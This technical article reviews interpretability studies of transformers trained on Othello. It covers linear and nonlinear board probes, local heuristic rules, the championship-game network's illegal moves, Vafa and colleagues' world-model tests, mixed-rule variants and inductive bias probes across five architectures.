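4   . . . W B . . .
5   . . . W B . . .
6   . . . W B . . .
7   . . . . . . . .
8   . . . . . . . .
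```

White's last move, E1, captured only D2, on the diagonal to C3. The discs from E2 to E6 stay black because there is no white disc at the far end of the column. However, because E1 was just played and E2 and E3 are both filled, the rule that Lin and colleagues found would push E2, E3 and E4 towards White, which is wrong for all three. If White had played E1 one turn earlier, in place of D6, E5 would still have held a white disc. White would have captured all three discs, and the rule would have been right.

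Other rules would favour Black. For example, Black captured E2 three moves ago by enclosing it between D2 and F2. Suppose a rule that detects this capture adds 2 to the log-odds that E2 is "mine", meaning Black's, and the E1 rule subtracts 3. The total is −1, so a probe would give "yours" a probability of 73 percent. If a later layer detects that no white disc closes the column and adds 4, the total becomes 3 and the probability of "mine" rises to 95 percent. If that layer adds only 0.5, the total is −0.5 and the decoded board shows a white disc on E2.

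On the true board, Black has ten legal moves: B2, B3, C1, C2, C4, C5, C6, C7, D1 and D7. If E2 were white, F1 would also be legal, because Black would enclose E2 diagonally between F1 and D3. A neuron that detects this diagonal and receives a board with E2 white would correctly raise the probability of F1. The result would be the typical error on the wrong-board reading, an illegal move that is legal on the decoded board.

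The consequences depend on which disc is wrong:

| Black disc represented as white | Effect on the moves that appear legal |
|---|---|
| E2 | F1 is added |
| E3 | C1 drops out |
| E4 | F5 is added |
| E2, E3 and E4 | F1 and F5 are added, C1 drops out |

A count of illegal moves would miss the error on E3 entirely, because its only effect is that the network overlooks a legal move.

### Whether a patchwork of rules can be a board

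The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell takes these findings as evidence against an abstract world model. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), she says a world model must capture something causal about the world, be abstract or compressed, and be easy for the system to use. She accepts that editing the network's board showed that it was causal. But she compares a collection of heuristics to Ptolemy's epicycles, which used circles upon circles to predict the planets' positions, and contrasts it with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. She argues that such a collection could not easily adapt to Othello on a 10-by-10 board.

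The larger board is an awkward test, because the network has no tokens for the additional squares and could not output a move there even if it had learnt the rules in general form. The objection is stronger for the ordinary board, because the E1 neuron is useful in only one column, whereas a person who understands captures in one column also understands them in the next.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, define a world model by what the network represents, and leave open how it computes it. All three also worked on the original Othello study. Let $w$ be the state of the world, $\alpha(w)$ the input it produces, and $f_1$ the part of the network that turns this input into activations. The network contains a world model if

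$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w),$$

where $g$ is a simple readout, such as a linear probe, and $\varphi$ is a simple description of the world, here the content of each square. A further condition requires that the model help determine the output. The E1 rule is part of $f_1$, on which the definition places almost no restrictions. It only excludes cases where an equally simple readout could get the same description directly from the input.

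Under the definition, not every accurate system has a model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that a lookup table that returns the right tic-tac-toe board for every list of moves would not usefully count as one. Mitchell's side could reply that a large enough collection of local rules starts to resemble such a table. But a table needs an entry for every list, while the Othello rules combine to handle games the network has never seen. They also build an intermediate board, which researchers can edit to change the network's moves.

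Singh and colleagues tested whether the network holds more than one such board. After the sixth layer, they removed the two directions that their probe used for each square and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4 to 33 percent, which is chance level for three possible answers. This counts against the idea that the original probe assembles each square from information scattered through the activations, since the new probe should then have found some of that information. But the figure is oddly low. In the tests by Nanda and colleagues, always guessing a square's most common content at that stage of the game was right 62 percent of the time, so the new probe apparently could not do even that. The new probe could also have missed a copy of the board stored in nonlinear form.

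A transformer of this size also probably couldn't do much better than a patchwork. Working out which discs move 20 flips requires the board after move 19, but each layer can only use what earlier layers have computed at earlier moves. If the board after move 19 is complete in layer six, the computation for move 20 can first use it in layer seven, when the board after move 20 should be finished too. The network therefore has to work out flips from incomplete boards, and a reasonable way to do so is to use rules that are usually right and correct their errors in later layers.

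The large number of local detectors is weak evidence against a compact rule. Applying the rule about enclosing discs to every starting square, direction and length of line on an 8-by-8 board gives 1,036 patterns, so a flawless program that checked all of them at once would also look like a thousand unrelated detectors. This argument is stronger for legal moves than for flips, because a flawless program would not have misfired in seven of 44 cases, as the E1 neuron did.

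An eight-layer network could still be capable of something better than a patchwork of local rules. It may already have it, since Singh and colleagues cite work by Jim Maar on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next across the whole board, which local rules do not describe. One could also look for the E1 rule at A5, D8 and H4, which are equivalent to E1 by the symmetry of the starting position. A network that had learnt something general should treat all four squares alike.

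Local rules are compatible with the wrong-board reading, and they explain how a model could get one square wrong while getting its neighbours right. They support the no-board reading only where they produce a move without using the internal board state, as may happen late in the game. Beckmann and Queloz argue more generally that sophisticated mechanisms and simple heuristics coexist in one network, so researchers should ask which of them performs a given task.

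The training-games reading also gains some support, even though the games were random. The E1 rule was right in 37 of 44 cases, and that rate depends on how often a random move to E1 captures the column below it. Strong players choose their moves for a reason, so the same rule could be right more or less often in their games.

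## An Othello model trained on championship games

Li and colleagues also trained a second network of the same eight-layer design on games between strong human players. They took 7,605 games from one online archive and 132,921 from another, and set aside a fifth of the total for testing. That left about 112,000 games for training, compared with 20 million for the random-game network. The championship network's most probable move was illegal 5.17 percent of the time on its test games, compared with 0.01 percent for the random-game network on its own test games.

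The idea that errors come from the training games is most plausible for this model, because expert games show only a narrow selection of the legal moves. But these games contain no illegal moves, so it is less clear that patterns in them can explain why one in twenty of the model's predictions is illegal.

### About six wrong squares per board

Li and colleagues trained the same kind of nonlinear probe on the championship network, and it misclassified 12.8 percent of squares after the first layer. The error fell to 9.4 percent, or about six squares per board, after the fourth layer and rose to 12.4 percent after the eighth.

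After one layer, the two trained networks have similar error rates, 12.8 and 11.3 percent. The later layers of the random-game network cut its error to 1.7 percent, while those of the championship network reduce its error only a little. The later layers mainly compute which discs have flipped, so the championship network is probably weak at tracking flips rather than at telling filled squares from empty ones. In an average position, about 47 percent of squares hold a disc. If all the errors concern colour, an error of 9.4 percent over the whole board means one disc in five has the wrong colour.

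That is still better than ignoring flips. In Garg's random games, a classifier that had data on who placed each disc and when, but computed no flips, got about 36 percent of discs wrong. The figure could differ for championship games, because strong players don't flip discs at random.

Some of the six wrong squares may be probe errors. Even on the random-game network, Garg's nonlinear probe for black, white and empty, which was trained on relatively few positions, got only 89 percent of squares right. Li and colleagues also used only this less suitable coding on the championship network, because they published before anyone had tried coding discs as mine and yours. But their probe got only 1.7 percent of squares wrong on the random-game network, compared with 9.4 percent on the championship network, so most of the difference probably comes from the networks.

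The championship network exceeds the random-game network far more in illegal moves than in wrong squares. Its probe error is 5.5 times as high, but its top-1 illegal rate is about 90 times as high using Garg's count for the random-game network, and 500 times as high using Li and colleagues' count. One explanation is that the probe misread most of the random-game network's wrong squares, so that network's internal board was more accurate than the comparison suggests. Another is that a single wrong disc often doesn't affect any legal move, whereas at least one of six is likely to. A third is that many of the championship network's illegal moves don't come from its internal board.

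### The same network on random games

In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024) tested the championship network on 1,000 games of random legal moves. Averaged over all stages of the game, its next move was legal 95 percent of the time, almost exactly the rate that Li and colleagues measured on expert games. If the network mostly imitated familiar play, it should have broken the rules much more often in the random games, which were unlike those it learnt from.

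The network still produces a legal move in nineteen out of twenty random positions, which counts against the simplest form of the training-games reading. If it had learnt only which moves experts like to play, it would have little basis for choosing a legal move in these positions. It must have learnt something about legality that carries over to positions no expert would reach.

However, accuracy stayed below average between about move 10 and move 30. After 15 random moves, only 88 percent of the network's choices were legal. Rohekar and colleagues suggest that memorised statistics may be enough near the start, when there are few legal moves. Li and colleagues give no figures by stage for expert games, so it is unclear whether accuracy drops at the same stage in those games.

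A mid-game dip need not come from expert training. *othello gpt 0* (2025), which describes a replication on random games, reports that 0.03 percent of the model's moves were illegal overall, with none in the first eleven moves and a peak of 1.4 percent at move 27. If the overall and peak rates come from the same test, move 27 accounts for about three quarters of the errors, so the exact peak may be due to chance in a small sample.

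Rohekar and colleagues also looked inside the network for signs that a prediction would be illegal. They applied statistical tests of independence to the last layer's attention weights, which measure how strongly each move draws on each earlier one, to infer a graph of which moves depend on which. They then scored how clearly the weights supported such a graph. Legal predictions became more common as the score rose. For games cut off after 15 to 22 moves, the difference in score between legal and illegal predictions was statistically significant. Removing the attention heads with the lowest scores also lowered the rate of legal predictions less than removing those with the highest.

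These results link illegal moves to a failure to work out how the earlier moves relate to each other, which a network that only repeated popular moves would not need to do. But a graph of moves does not show which disc the network had wrong on its internal board. The choice of layer is also questionable, because the network trained on random games seems to stop using its board before the last layer.

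### Which squares influence a prediction

Li and colleagues used their editing method to find out which squares the network's favourite move depends on. They flip the content of one square $s$ in the internal board, measure the move's probability again, and record the drop

$$S_s = p_0 - p_s,$$

where $p_0$ is the probability before the edit and $p_s$ the probability after it. Repeating this for every square gives what they call a latent saliency map.

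If a network's predictions depend only on which moves are legal, the map should be sparse and omit even some of the discs that the move flips. For example, if a black move encloses three white discs in a row, turning the second one black leaves the move legal, because the first is then enclosed between two black discs. If a move captures in two directions, no single change along one of them makes it illegal. The random-game network's maps fit this pattern closely, with high values on the squares that make the move legal and low values almost everywhere else.

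In the championship network's maps, the squares that determine whether a move is legal usually have high values, but so do many others. Li and colleagues attribute this to strategy, since a strong move depends on features of the whole board. That is plausible, and the training objective would favour learning strategy. But the edits rely on a probe that gets six squares wrong, so a change meant for one square may alter others, which could also produce high values across the map.

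The maps are the main evidence that the championship network uses its internal board. Li and colleagues' larger test of edited positions appears to cover only the random-game network.

### Different routes to the same board

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested both Othello networks without reading their activations. Their approach relies on Othello having a finite number of states and rules that determine where each move leads. In such a game, a state can be identified by the continuations that are legal from it, so two move sequences reach the same state if and only if they allow the same continuations.

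A difference between two boards may take several moves to affect which moves are legal. Suppose Black opens with C4 in one game and D3 in another. The boards differ, but White has the same three legal replies in both, C3, C5 and E3, so a network could list them perfectly even if it had confused the two boards. If White plays C3, however, Black can play C2 in the first game but not in the second.

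Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to show how badly a next-move test can mislead. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and may choose any column that is not full. A network that always gives each column a probability of one seventh keeps no record of the board, yet its next move is valid in more than 99 percent of states.

To apply this idea, they count a move as accepted if the network gives it a probability above 1 percent. Let $L(q)$ be the legal continuations from position $q$, and $L^m(s)$ the continuations that the network accepts, move by move, after the list $s$. The network has recovered the rules if

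$$L^m(s) = L(q)$$

for every list $s$ that leads to $q$.

The compression test compares two different games that reach the same board. It has the network generate 30 continuations after the first game's moves, then checks whether the network accepts every move of those continuations after the second game's moves. If it rejects any move, the pair scores zero. The boards come from 1,000 random games. Because random games soon diverge, the boards that two of them share must come mostly from the opening.

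The distinction test takes two different boards after the same number of moves. Let $D(q_1, q_2)$ be the shortest continuations that are legal from the first board and illegal from the second, such as "C3, C2" in the example above. Recall is the share of these that the network also treats differently:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|D(q_1, q_2) \cap (L^m(s_1) \setminus L^m(s_2))|}{|D(q_1, q_2)|}.$$

Precision is the share of the network's distinguishing continuations that are in fact legal from the first board and illegal from the second.

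| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the random-game network recovered the rules and the championship network did not. They add that the two had performed similarly on earlier tests, which is hard to reconcile with their error rates. The random-game network had a top-1 illegal rate of 0.01 percent and a probe error of 1.7 percent, compared with 5.17 and 9.4 percent for the championship network.

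The conclusion is right under the paper's definition, which requires the network to accept all legal moves and no others. But a perfect predictor of expert games would fail that test even if it computed every board without error.

The openings C4, C3, D3 and D3, C3, C4 lead to the same board, on which White can legally play only C5 or E3. The board is symmetrical about the diagonal from A1 to H8, and the two replies are mirror images, so neither is the better move. The two openings are also mirror images. If strong players habitually answered the first with C5 in 99.5 percent of games, the mirror-image habit would lead them to answer the second with E3 just as often. A network that predicted these replies accurately would give E3 a probability of 0.5 percent after the first opening, which is below the threshold, and 99.5 percent after the second, so it would fail the compression test.

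Much weaker habits than this would also be enough to produce a score of zero. Thirty continuations of about 50 moves each give some 1,500 chances for a mismatch. If one position in ten contains a legal move with a probability of 1.5 percent after one list and 0.9 percent after the other, the chance of drawing at least one such move, and so scoring zero, is about 90 percent. This is not a problem for the random-game network, because it gives most legal moves a probability of around 10 percent and illegal ones almost zero, both far from the threshold.

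Recall is low for a similar reason. A network can distinguish two boards only by a continuation that it accepts after the first list of moves, and it will reject legal moves that strong players avoid. If it gave a probability above 1 percent to only half of all legal moves, it would accept about a quarter of two-move continuations, however well it represented the board. The measured recall of 0.27 therefore does not show whether the network represents the board well.

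The championship network's scores thus show that it did not learn the full set of legal moves, but not that it confuses one board with another. Predicting a move that the rules forbid would still be an error.

### Games with replaced moves

Another experiment by Vafa and colleagues depends less on which moves the network tends to play. They let each network play whole games, but at each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced its move with a different legal one, either picked at random or the one the network ranked lowest. They then counted the games in which every move was legal.

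| Share of moves replaced | Championship network, random replacement | Championship network, lowest-ranked replacement | Random-game network, random replacement | Random-game network, lowest-ranked replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 66% | 70% | 99% | 98% |
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 97% | 99% |
| 25% | 1% | 1% | 97% | 96% |
| 50% | 1% | 0% | 99% | 97% |

The fall from 100 to 66 percent is less dramatic than it looks, because a 1 percent chance of replacement at each of 59 turns disturbs about 45 percent of games. If the other 55 percent all stayed legal, as undisturbed games did, then about a quarter of the disturbed games must have stayed legal too.

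An ordinary error rate would produce nearly the same result. If each move after the first replacement has a 5.17 percent chance of being illegal, the rate Li and colleagues measured on expert games, about 68 percent of all games should be legal. The two measured values are on either side of 68 percent. The random-game network's results also follow from its usual error rate, since 96 or 97 percent of whole games are legal when each move has a 0.06 percent chance of being illegal.

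The 100 percent score for undisturbed games is odd, because at an error rate of 5.17 percent per move, only about 4 percent of games should get through 59 moves without an illegal one. A likely reason is that the network always played its most probable move, as Vafa and colleagues' networks did in a related experiment on taxi routes. It would then have played the same game every time, presumably along lines common in its training games. A perfect score on that one game would be weak evidence of how well the network follows the rules.

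Frequent replacements cause more illegal play than the usual error rate can explain. With half the moves replaced, the same calculation predicts that about 22 percent of games stay legal, but the measured shares were 1 and 0 percent. This suggests that the network does worse as play moves away from expert games, as the training-games reading predicts. The results also conflict with the 95 percent that Rohekar and colleagues found on fully random games. The two teams may have counted differently. For example, one may have counted a game as a failure when the network chose an illegal move, even if the experimenters were about to replace that move. This would explain only part of the gap between their results.

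### Fewer games or a different kind of game

The championship network had far fewer training games than the other network, and only its games were purposeful. Either difference could explain its illegal moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that networks learn how a world works only as far as their training games or texts require. That conclusion fits the results but doesn't settle whether the amount of data or the kind of play matters more.

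The shortage of data might well by itself explain the championship network's illegal moves. Baldwin's network, trained on 5 million random games, chose illegal moves about 0.2 percent of the time, while Garg's, trained on 20 million, did so 0.06 percent of the time. If the rate kept rising at that pace with fewer games, a network trained on 112,000 random games would choose illegal moves about 6 percent of the time, close to the championship network's 5.17 percent. But two separate training runs are too few to support such a long extrapolation, and using Li and colleagues' lower figure of 0.01 percent would give an absurd result.

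The network has about 25 million weights but was trained on fewer than 7 million different moves from championship games. It could therefore lower its training loss considerably by memorising games, without computing which discs each move flips.

The taxi experiment is evidence for the other factor. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on directions for trips through Manhattan: 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and 91 million random walks. When they replaced 10 percent of turns with the network's lowest-ranked valid turn, 6 percent of trips stayed valid for the network trained on shortest routes, 4 percent for the one trained on simulated-traffic routes, and nearly all for the one trained on random walks. The simulated-traffic network was much larger than the shortest-route network and had ten times as many routes, so more purposeful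 data apparently did not help, at least over this range.

Chawla and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yuan and Søgaard as evidence that the original Othello finding holds across network designs and training set-ups. This makes it less likely that the internal board was peculiar to one network, but it doesn't alone explain the championship network's errors. A direct test of the cause of those errors would involve training one network on 112,000 random games and another on 20 million strong games, which a game engine could supply. For chess, Balogh and Jelasity trained networks on expert and random sets of 500,000 games each, so a difference in size doesn't affect their comparison of the two kinds of games.

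### What the training games can explain

Training pushes the network to match how often each move follows a given sequence of moves in the training games. This explains two of the championship network's departures from the rules without assuming any error in its internal board state. The network gives little probability to legal moves that strong players avoid, because those moves are rare in the games. It also makes different predictions for the same board when it is reached by different sequences of moves, because players who choose different sequences tend to continue differently.

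A preference for strategically good moves cannot explain why the model predicts illegal moves, because strong players never make them.

The training games can, however, explain why this failure persists. If a network gives illegal moves 5 percent of its probability and distributes the rest correctly, its average loss rises by only $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$. With a limited number of games, it may reduce its loss more by learning which moves strong players prefer than by tracking every disc. Expert games also rarely include positions that follow bad moves, so a learned rule for flipping discs that fails in those positions adds little to the training loss.

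Under the training-games reading, the illegal move could come from a wrong disc on the internal board or from a learned pattern that the network applies without using the board position. The training-games reading therefore doesn't establish whether the wrong-board or no-board reading is correct.

Checking whether the network's illegal moves are legal on the decoded board would reveal little about their cause, because the average decoded board has six wrong squares and many illegal moves would look legal on it by chance. Better tests would be to correct the wrong squares or to check how often the same move follows similar positions in the championship games. Neither Li and colleagues nor Rohekar and colleagues report any of these tests for this network. Wrong discs are a plausible cause of many of its illegal moves, since one disc in five on the decoded board seems to have the wrong colour,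 but nobody has shown how many they cause.

### When an illegal move is the right prediction

An illegal move can be a correct prediction if the training games follow more than one set of rules. Chawla and colleagues trained networks of the usual eight-layer design on 40 million random games, half of them ordinary Othello and half a variant with the same board and tokens.

The NoMidFlip variant has the same starting position as ordinary Othello and the same rule for where players may move, but a move flips only the two outermost discs of each line it encloses. The two games therefore stay identical until a move encloses three or more discs in one line.

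This happens, for instance, when White plays E1 after D3, E3, F2, E2, F3, C3 and D2. The move encloses three black discs, E2, E3 and E4, between E1 and the white disc at E5. In ordinary Othello all three turn white, while in NoMidFlip E3 stays black. The network receives the same eight moves in either case, so its input does not determine which board is correct.

The best prediction weighs the two games by how probable each is, given the moves so far:

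$$P(m \mid s) = P(g_1 \mid s)\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[m \in V_1(s)]}{|V_1(s)|} + P(g_2 \mid s)\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[m \in V_2(s)]}{|V_2(s)|}.$$

Here $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the games, $V_1(s)$ and $V_2(s)$ are their sets of legal moves after the move list $s$, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Up to White's last move, the two games had the same legal moves at every turn, so each game has a probability of one half. Black now has six legal moves in ordinary Othello and eight in NoMidFlip.

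| Black's next move | Legal in Othello | Legal in NoMidFlip | Best prediction for each move |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3, C2, C5, D1, F1, F5 | Yes | Yes | $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac16 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac18 \approx 14.6\%$ |
| C1, E6 | No | Yes | $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac18 \approx 6.3\%$ |

A network that predicts perfectly thus gives 12.5 percent of its probability to moves that ordinary Othello forbids. Someone testing it as an Othello model would count these as errors. If Black plays C1, the game must be NoMidFlip, and the network's predictions no longer mix the two games. If Black plays F1, ordinary Othello becomes slightly more likely, at 57 percent, because it allowed fewer moves.

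The networks come close to this ideal. Chawla and colleagues score predictions on a scale where 0 means guessing uniformly and 1 means matching the best prediction. The network trained on both games scored 0.991 on Othello and 0.983 on NoMidFlip, slightly below networks trained on one game.

The network uses mostly the same board representation for both games. Editing the board with a probe trained on one game changed the predicted moves for the other almost as well as editing it with the matching probe. The representations differ mainly on squares whose contents often differ between the two games. In the last layer, the probability that a square's contents differ accounts for 95 percent of the variation in how much the representations differ. After ambiguous openings, probes could also recover the NoMidFlip contents of squares where the games differed. They were most accurate in layer five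 and became less accurate later in the game.

The model selects between the boards in its middle layers. From layer five onwards, a linear probe estimates with about 90 percent accuracy how likely each game is, but in the first four layers it does no better than a probe given only the raw moves. The feed-forward part of layer four writes most of this signal, specifically for the squares where the games differ, and a single attention head in layer five passes it on.

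The researchers then tested whether this signal affects the model's moves. On ambiguous openings, they measured how the model divided probability between moves legal only in Othello and moves legal only in NoMidFlip. The Othello moves received 48 percent. Strengthening the signal for Othello raised this share to 68 percent, and strengthening the signal for NoMidFlip lowered it to 1 percent. The same adjustment to the next most important head in layer five had no effect.

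In a related test, adding a NoMidFlip signal in layer five changed the predicted moves but barely changed the accuracy of the decoded NoMidFlip board. Comparing illegal moves with a decoded board can therefore be misleading. A probe trained on ordinary Othello decodes a board on which C1 is illegal, so the move would seem to have come from no board, when it came from a second board that the probe was not trained to decode.

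Championship games all follow the same rules, so a mixture of this kind can't explain the championship network's illegal moves. If a network's internal state left a disc's colour uncertain, the network could similarly combine predictions for two possible boards, but the moves determine the disc's true colour, and combining the two would make its predictions worse.

A second variant shows more directly how training games affect the model's internal board. In DelFlank, the starting discs are spread out, players may move next to any disc of their own, and enclosed discs disappear. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19,500 to also be legal in ordinary Othello up to move 5, about 19 up to move 10, and at most one beyond move 12. A longer move sequence that is legal in both games therefore almost certainly comes from ordinary Othello, and tracking the DelFlank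 board as well would hardly help the network predict the next move.

The network largely stops tracking the DelFlank board on such lists. A layer-five probe for the Othello board was about 99 percent accurate, while the DelFlank probe, which works well on typical DelFlank games, fell to 67 percent. Pushing the activations towards DelFlank in layer two raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77 percent. The same push in layer five had almost no effect on the predicted moves, so the choice between games seems to be made in the early layers. The DelFlank board is wrong in these cases because the training games almost never required it. The championship network may likewise track the board poorly in positions that strong players avoid, although it has only one correct board to track. Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once and always mixed two games in equal parts, so it is unknown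 how rare a kind of position must be before a network stops tracking its board accurately.

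## Othello models that recover enough of the board to find the legal moves

In ordinary Othello, too, a network can find the next player's legal moves without tracking the whole board, because many discs could be either colour without changing those moves. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained Othello networks further to output the board, and found that the networks often rebuilt just enough of it to get the legal moves right. The 2024 tests of the championship network, also led by Keyon Vafa, examined which moves a finished network accepts, whereas the 2025 study examines what a network learns from a few examples of a new task.

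### Two boards with the same legal moves

An Othello game can open C4, C5, B6, B5, C6, D7. If Black plays C6 before B6, the moves are C4, C5, C6, B5, B6, D7. Both games are legal and leave discs on the same ten squares with Black to move, but the disc on D5 is a different color.

```
 C4 C5 B6 B5 C6 D7        C4 C5 C6 B5 B6 D7

    A B C D E F              A B C D E F
4   . . B B B .          4   . . B B B .
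5   . W B B W .          5   . W B W W .
6   . B W . . .          6   . B W . . .
7   . . . W . .          7   . . . W . .
```

In both games, Black's move to C6 turns D5 black by enclosing it between C6 and E4. In the second game, Black plays C6 early, and White's next move, B5, turns D5 white again.

Black has the same nine legal moves on both boards: A5, A6, B4, B7, C7, D6, E6, F5 and F6. F5, for example, is legal on the left board because it encloses E5 between F5 and D5, and on the right board because it encloses E5 and D5 between F5 and C5.

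A network trained on random games should therefore give each of these nine moves a probability of one ninth for both boards. Its loss is $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ whether or not it represents the colour of D5 correctly, so this prediction doesn't train it to distinguish the two boards.

The difference can change which moves are legal one move later. If Black plays A5, White can answer A4, A6, C3, E3 or F3 on either board, but B3 and D3 are legal only if D5 is white. Suppose the two games are equally common and a network does not distinguish between them. Its best prediction gives B3 and D3 about 7 percent each, so it assigns 14 percent of its probability to illegal moves when D5 is black. Its average loss on this move is about 0.11 higher than that of a network that distinguishes the two boards.

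Training therefore rewards tracking D5, but only through later moves. The input after A5 still contains all the earlier moves, so the network could also wait to work out D5's colour until a prediction depends on it.

### The inductive bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize from a few examples in one way rather than another. Vafa and colleagues argue that this tendency reveals whether a network has a model of its domain. In one experiment, a transformer predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly, but when they trained it further to output the forces on the planets, its answers followed no sensible law of gravity.

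Their test for Othello, the inductive bias probe, examines how the network generalizes from new examples, whereas the probes in earlier experiments read its activations. The researchers randomly assign 0 or 1 to each board and fine-tune the network (train it further) on a few lists of moves, each labeled with the value of the board it leads to. They then use the fine-tuned network to predict the labels of other lists. If the network generalizes based on the board, it should give the same label to two lists that lead to the same board, and its labels for lists that lead to different boards should match only by chance.

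Let $\phi(x)$ be the board after the list $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the answer of the network after fine-tuning on the small dataset $D$. The function $\mathbb{1}(a,b)$ equals 1 if $a$ and $b$ are the same and 0 otherwise. The bias towards respecting the board is the average agreement between lists with equal boards:

$$\text{R-IB} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat m_D(X_i), \hat m_D(X_j)) \mid \phi(X_i) = \phi(X_j)\right].$$

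The bias towards distinguishing boards is one minus the average agreement between lists with different boards:

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat m_D(X_i), \hat m_D(X_j)) \mid \phi(X_i) \neq \phi(X_j)\right].$$

Both averages cover pairs of lists and many datasets. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Because two coin tosses agree half the time, a linear rescaling would turn an agreement of $a$ on equal boards into $2a - 1$, and an agreement of $b$ on different boards into $2(1-b)$.

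A network needs to score high on both measures, because one that always answers 0 gets a perfect score for respecting the board and zero for distinguishing boards, while one that answers at random gets the reverse. If a network's answers don't depend on the board, $a$ equals $b$ and the two scores add up to 1. The excess over 1 therefore measures how much the answers depend on the board.

### Scores of five architectures

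The researchers pretrained five kinds of network on 20 million Othello games: a twelve-layer transformer, an RNN, an LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2. The last four process each game one move at a time and keep a running summary of the earlier moves. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned copies of each network that started from random weights.

All the pretrained networks had learnt to predict legal moves. The paper's main text says in one place that about 90 percent of their top predictions were legal, and in another that nearly 100 percent were. The appendix table supports the higher figure, with 99.2 percent for the RNN, 99.6 percent for the LSTM and 99.9 percent for the other three. The lower figure is probably left over from an earlier version of the paper.

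Each network went through 100 rounds of fine-tuning, with a different set of 100 labelled examples in each round. The table shows the resulting scores and how much their sum exceeds 1.

| Network | Respects equal boards | Distinguishes different boards | Sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, untrained | 0.228 | 0.990 | 0.22 |
| RNN, pretrained | 0.632 | 0.797 | 0.43 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.438 | 0.681 | 0.12 |
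| LSTM, pretrained | 0.563 | 0.610 | 0.17 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.708 | 0.843 | 0.55 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.703 | 0.624 | 0.33 |
| Mamba, untrained | 0.303 | 0.929 | 0.23 |
| Mamba, pretrained | 0.682 | 0.728 | 0.41 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.468 | 0.896 | 0.36 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.653 | 0.694 | 0.35 |

With linear rescaling, the pretrained transformer gave the same answer to 85 percent of pairs with equal boards and 69 percent of pairs with different boards. The ideal values would be 100 and 50 percent. The untrained transformer did as well on equal boards and better on different ones, at 58 percent. Learning to predict Othello moves made the transformer worse at this test, although it helped the RNN and Mamba. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks do not use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks.

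### Why a network with a good board could score badly

The untrained transformer may score high by tracking only which squares have been played and ignoring all flips. Move lists that lead to the same board contain the same moves in a different order, so such a network would treat equal boards alike. It could also separate most different boards.

The researchers tried to block this shortcut by using 210 openings that contain the same ten moves in different orders. But their data also include the shorter lists of moves at the start of each opening, for 2,100 lists in all, and the shorter lists often contain different moves. The shortcut fails only for pairs like the two games above, which contain the same moves but end on different boards. It could therefore explain much of the untrained transformer's score.

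The random labels cause another difficulty. Suppose a network represents all 64 squares perfectly and learns the labels through a linear readout of them. It will tend to give the same label to two boards that differ in a single disc unless the examples force it to separate them. In the ideal that Vafa and colleagues use, any assignment of labels to boards is equally plausible, so the similarity of two boards should not affect their predicted labels. The network would therefore score below 1 for distinguishing boards, even though it never confuses one board with another.

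A low score for respecting equal boards is harder to reconcile with a correct internal board, because a network that relied only on such a board would always give equal boards the same answer. However, the pretrained transformer's activations also contain information about the moves themselves, and the fine-tuned network can use that instead. When the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 10 to 500, the transformer's score for respecting equal boards fell from 0.862 to 0.578, while its score for distinguishing different boards rose from 0.363 to 0.853, perhaps because the network fitted more of the labels by memorising individual move lists.

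Pretraining helped much more on tasks with less arbitrary answers. The researchers fine-tuned the networks to judge which colour has more discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and which colour has more discs on the edge. The pretrained transformer scored 95.6 percent on the first task, 96.5 percent on the second and 99.6 percent on the third, while the untrained one scored 75.4, 85.5 and 96.7 percent. Pretraining improved accuracy for all five architectures on all three tasks. Since the answers depend on the colours of the discs, the networks had evidently learnt something about the board that they could reuse.

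Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better bias scores also do better on these three tasks, with correlations of up to 0.97, but they omit the signs of the correlations. They combine the two scores into the ratio $\text{R-IB}/(1 - \text{D-IB})$. Recalculating from their tables gives a correlation of −0.96 between this ratio and accuracy on the edge task, so networks with a higher ratio were less accurate. Much of this negative correlation comes from the untrained RNN, which has a ratio of about 23 because it gives nearly unrelated answers to different boards. The published numbers do not support using the ratio to predict which network will adapt best.

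### Grouping boards by their legal moves

If the fine-tuned networks do not fully follow the board, they might follow the legal moves instead. To test this, the researchers divided pairs of different boards into those with the same legal moves and those with different legal moves, then calculated the score for distinguishing boards in each group. A network that groups boards by their legal moves should do worse on pairs with the same legal moves, such as the two boards drawn above.

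| Pretrained network | Different boards, same legal moves | Different boards, different legal moves | All pairs of different boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.521 | 0.798 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.519 | 0.610 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.458 | 0.625 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.485 | 0.729 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.553 | 0.694 | 0.694 |

All five networks did worse on different boards with the same legal moves, and Vafa and colleagues found each gap statistically significant. They take this as evidence that the networks are biased towards the set of legal moves rather than the board.

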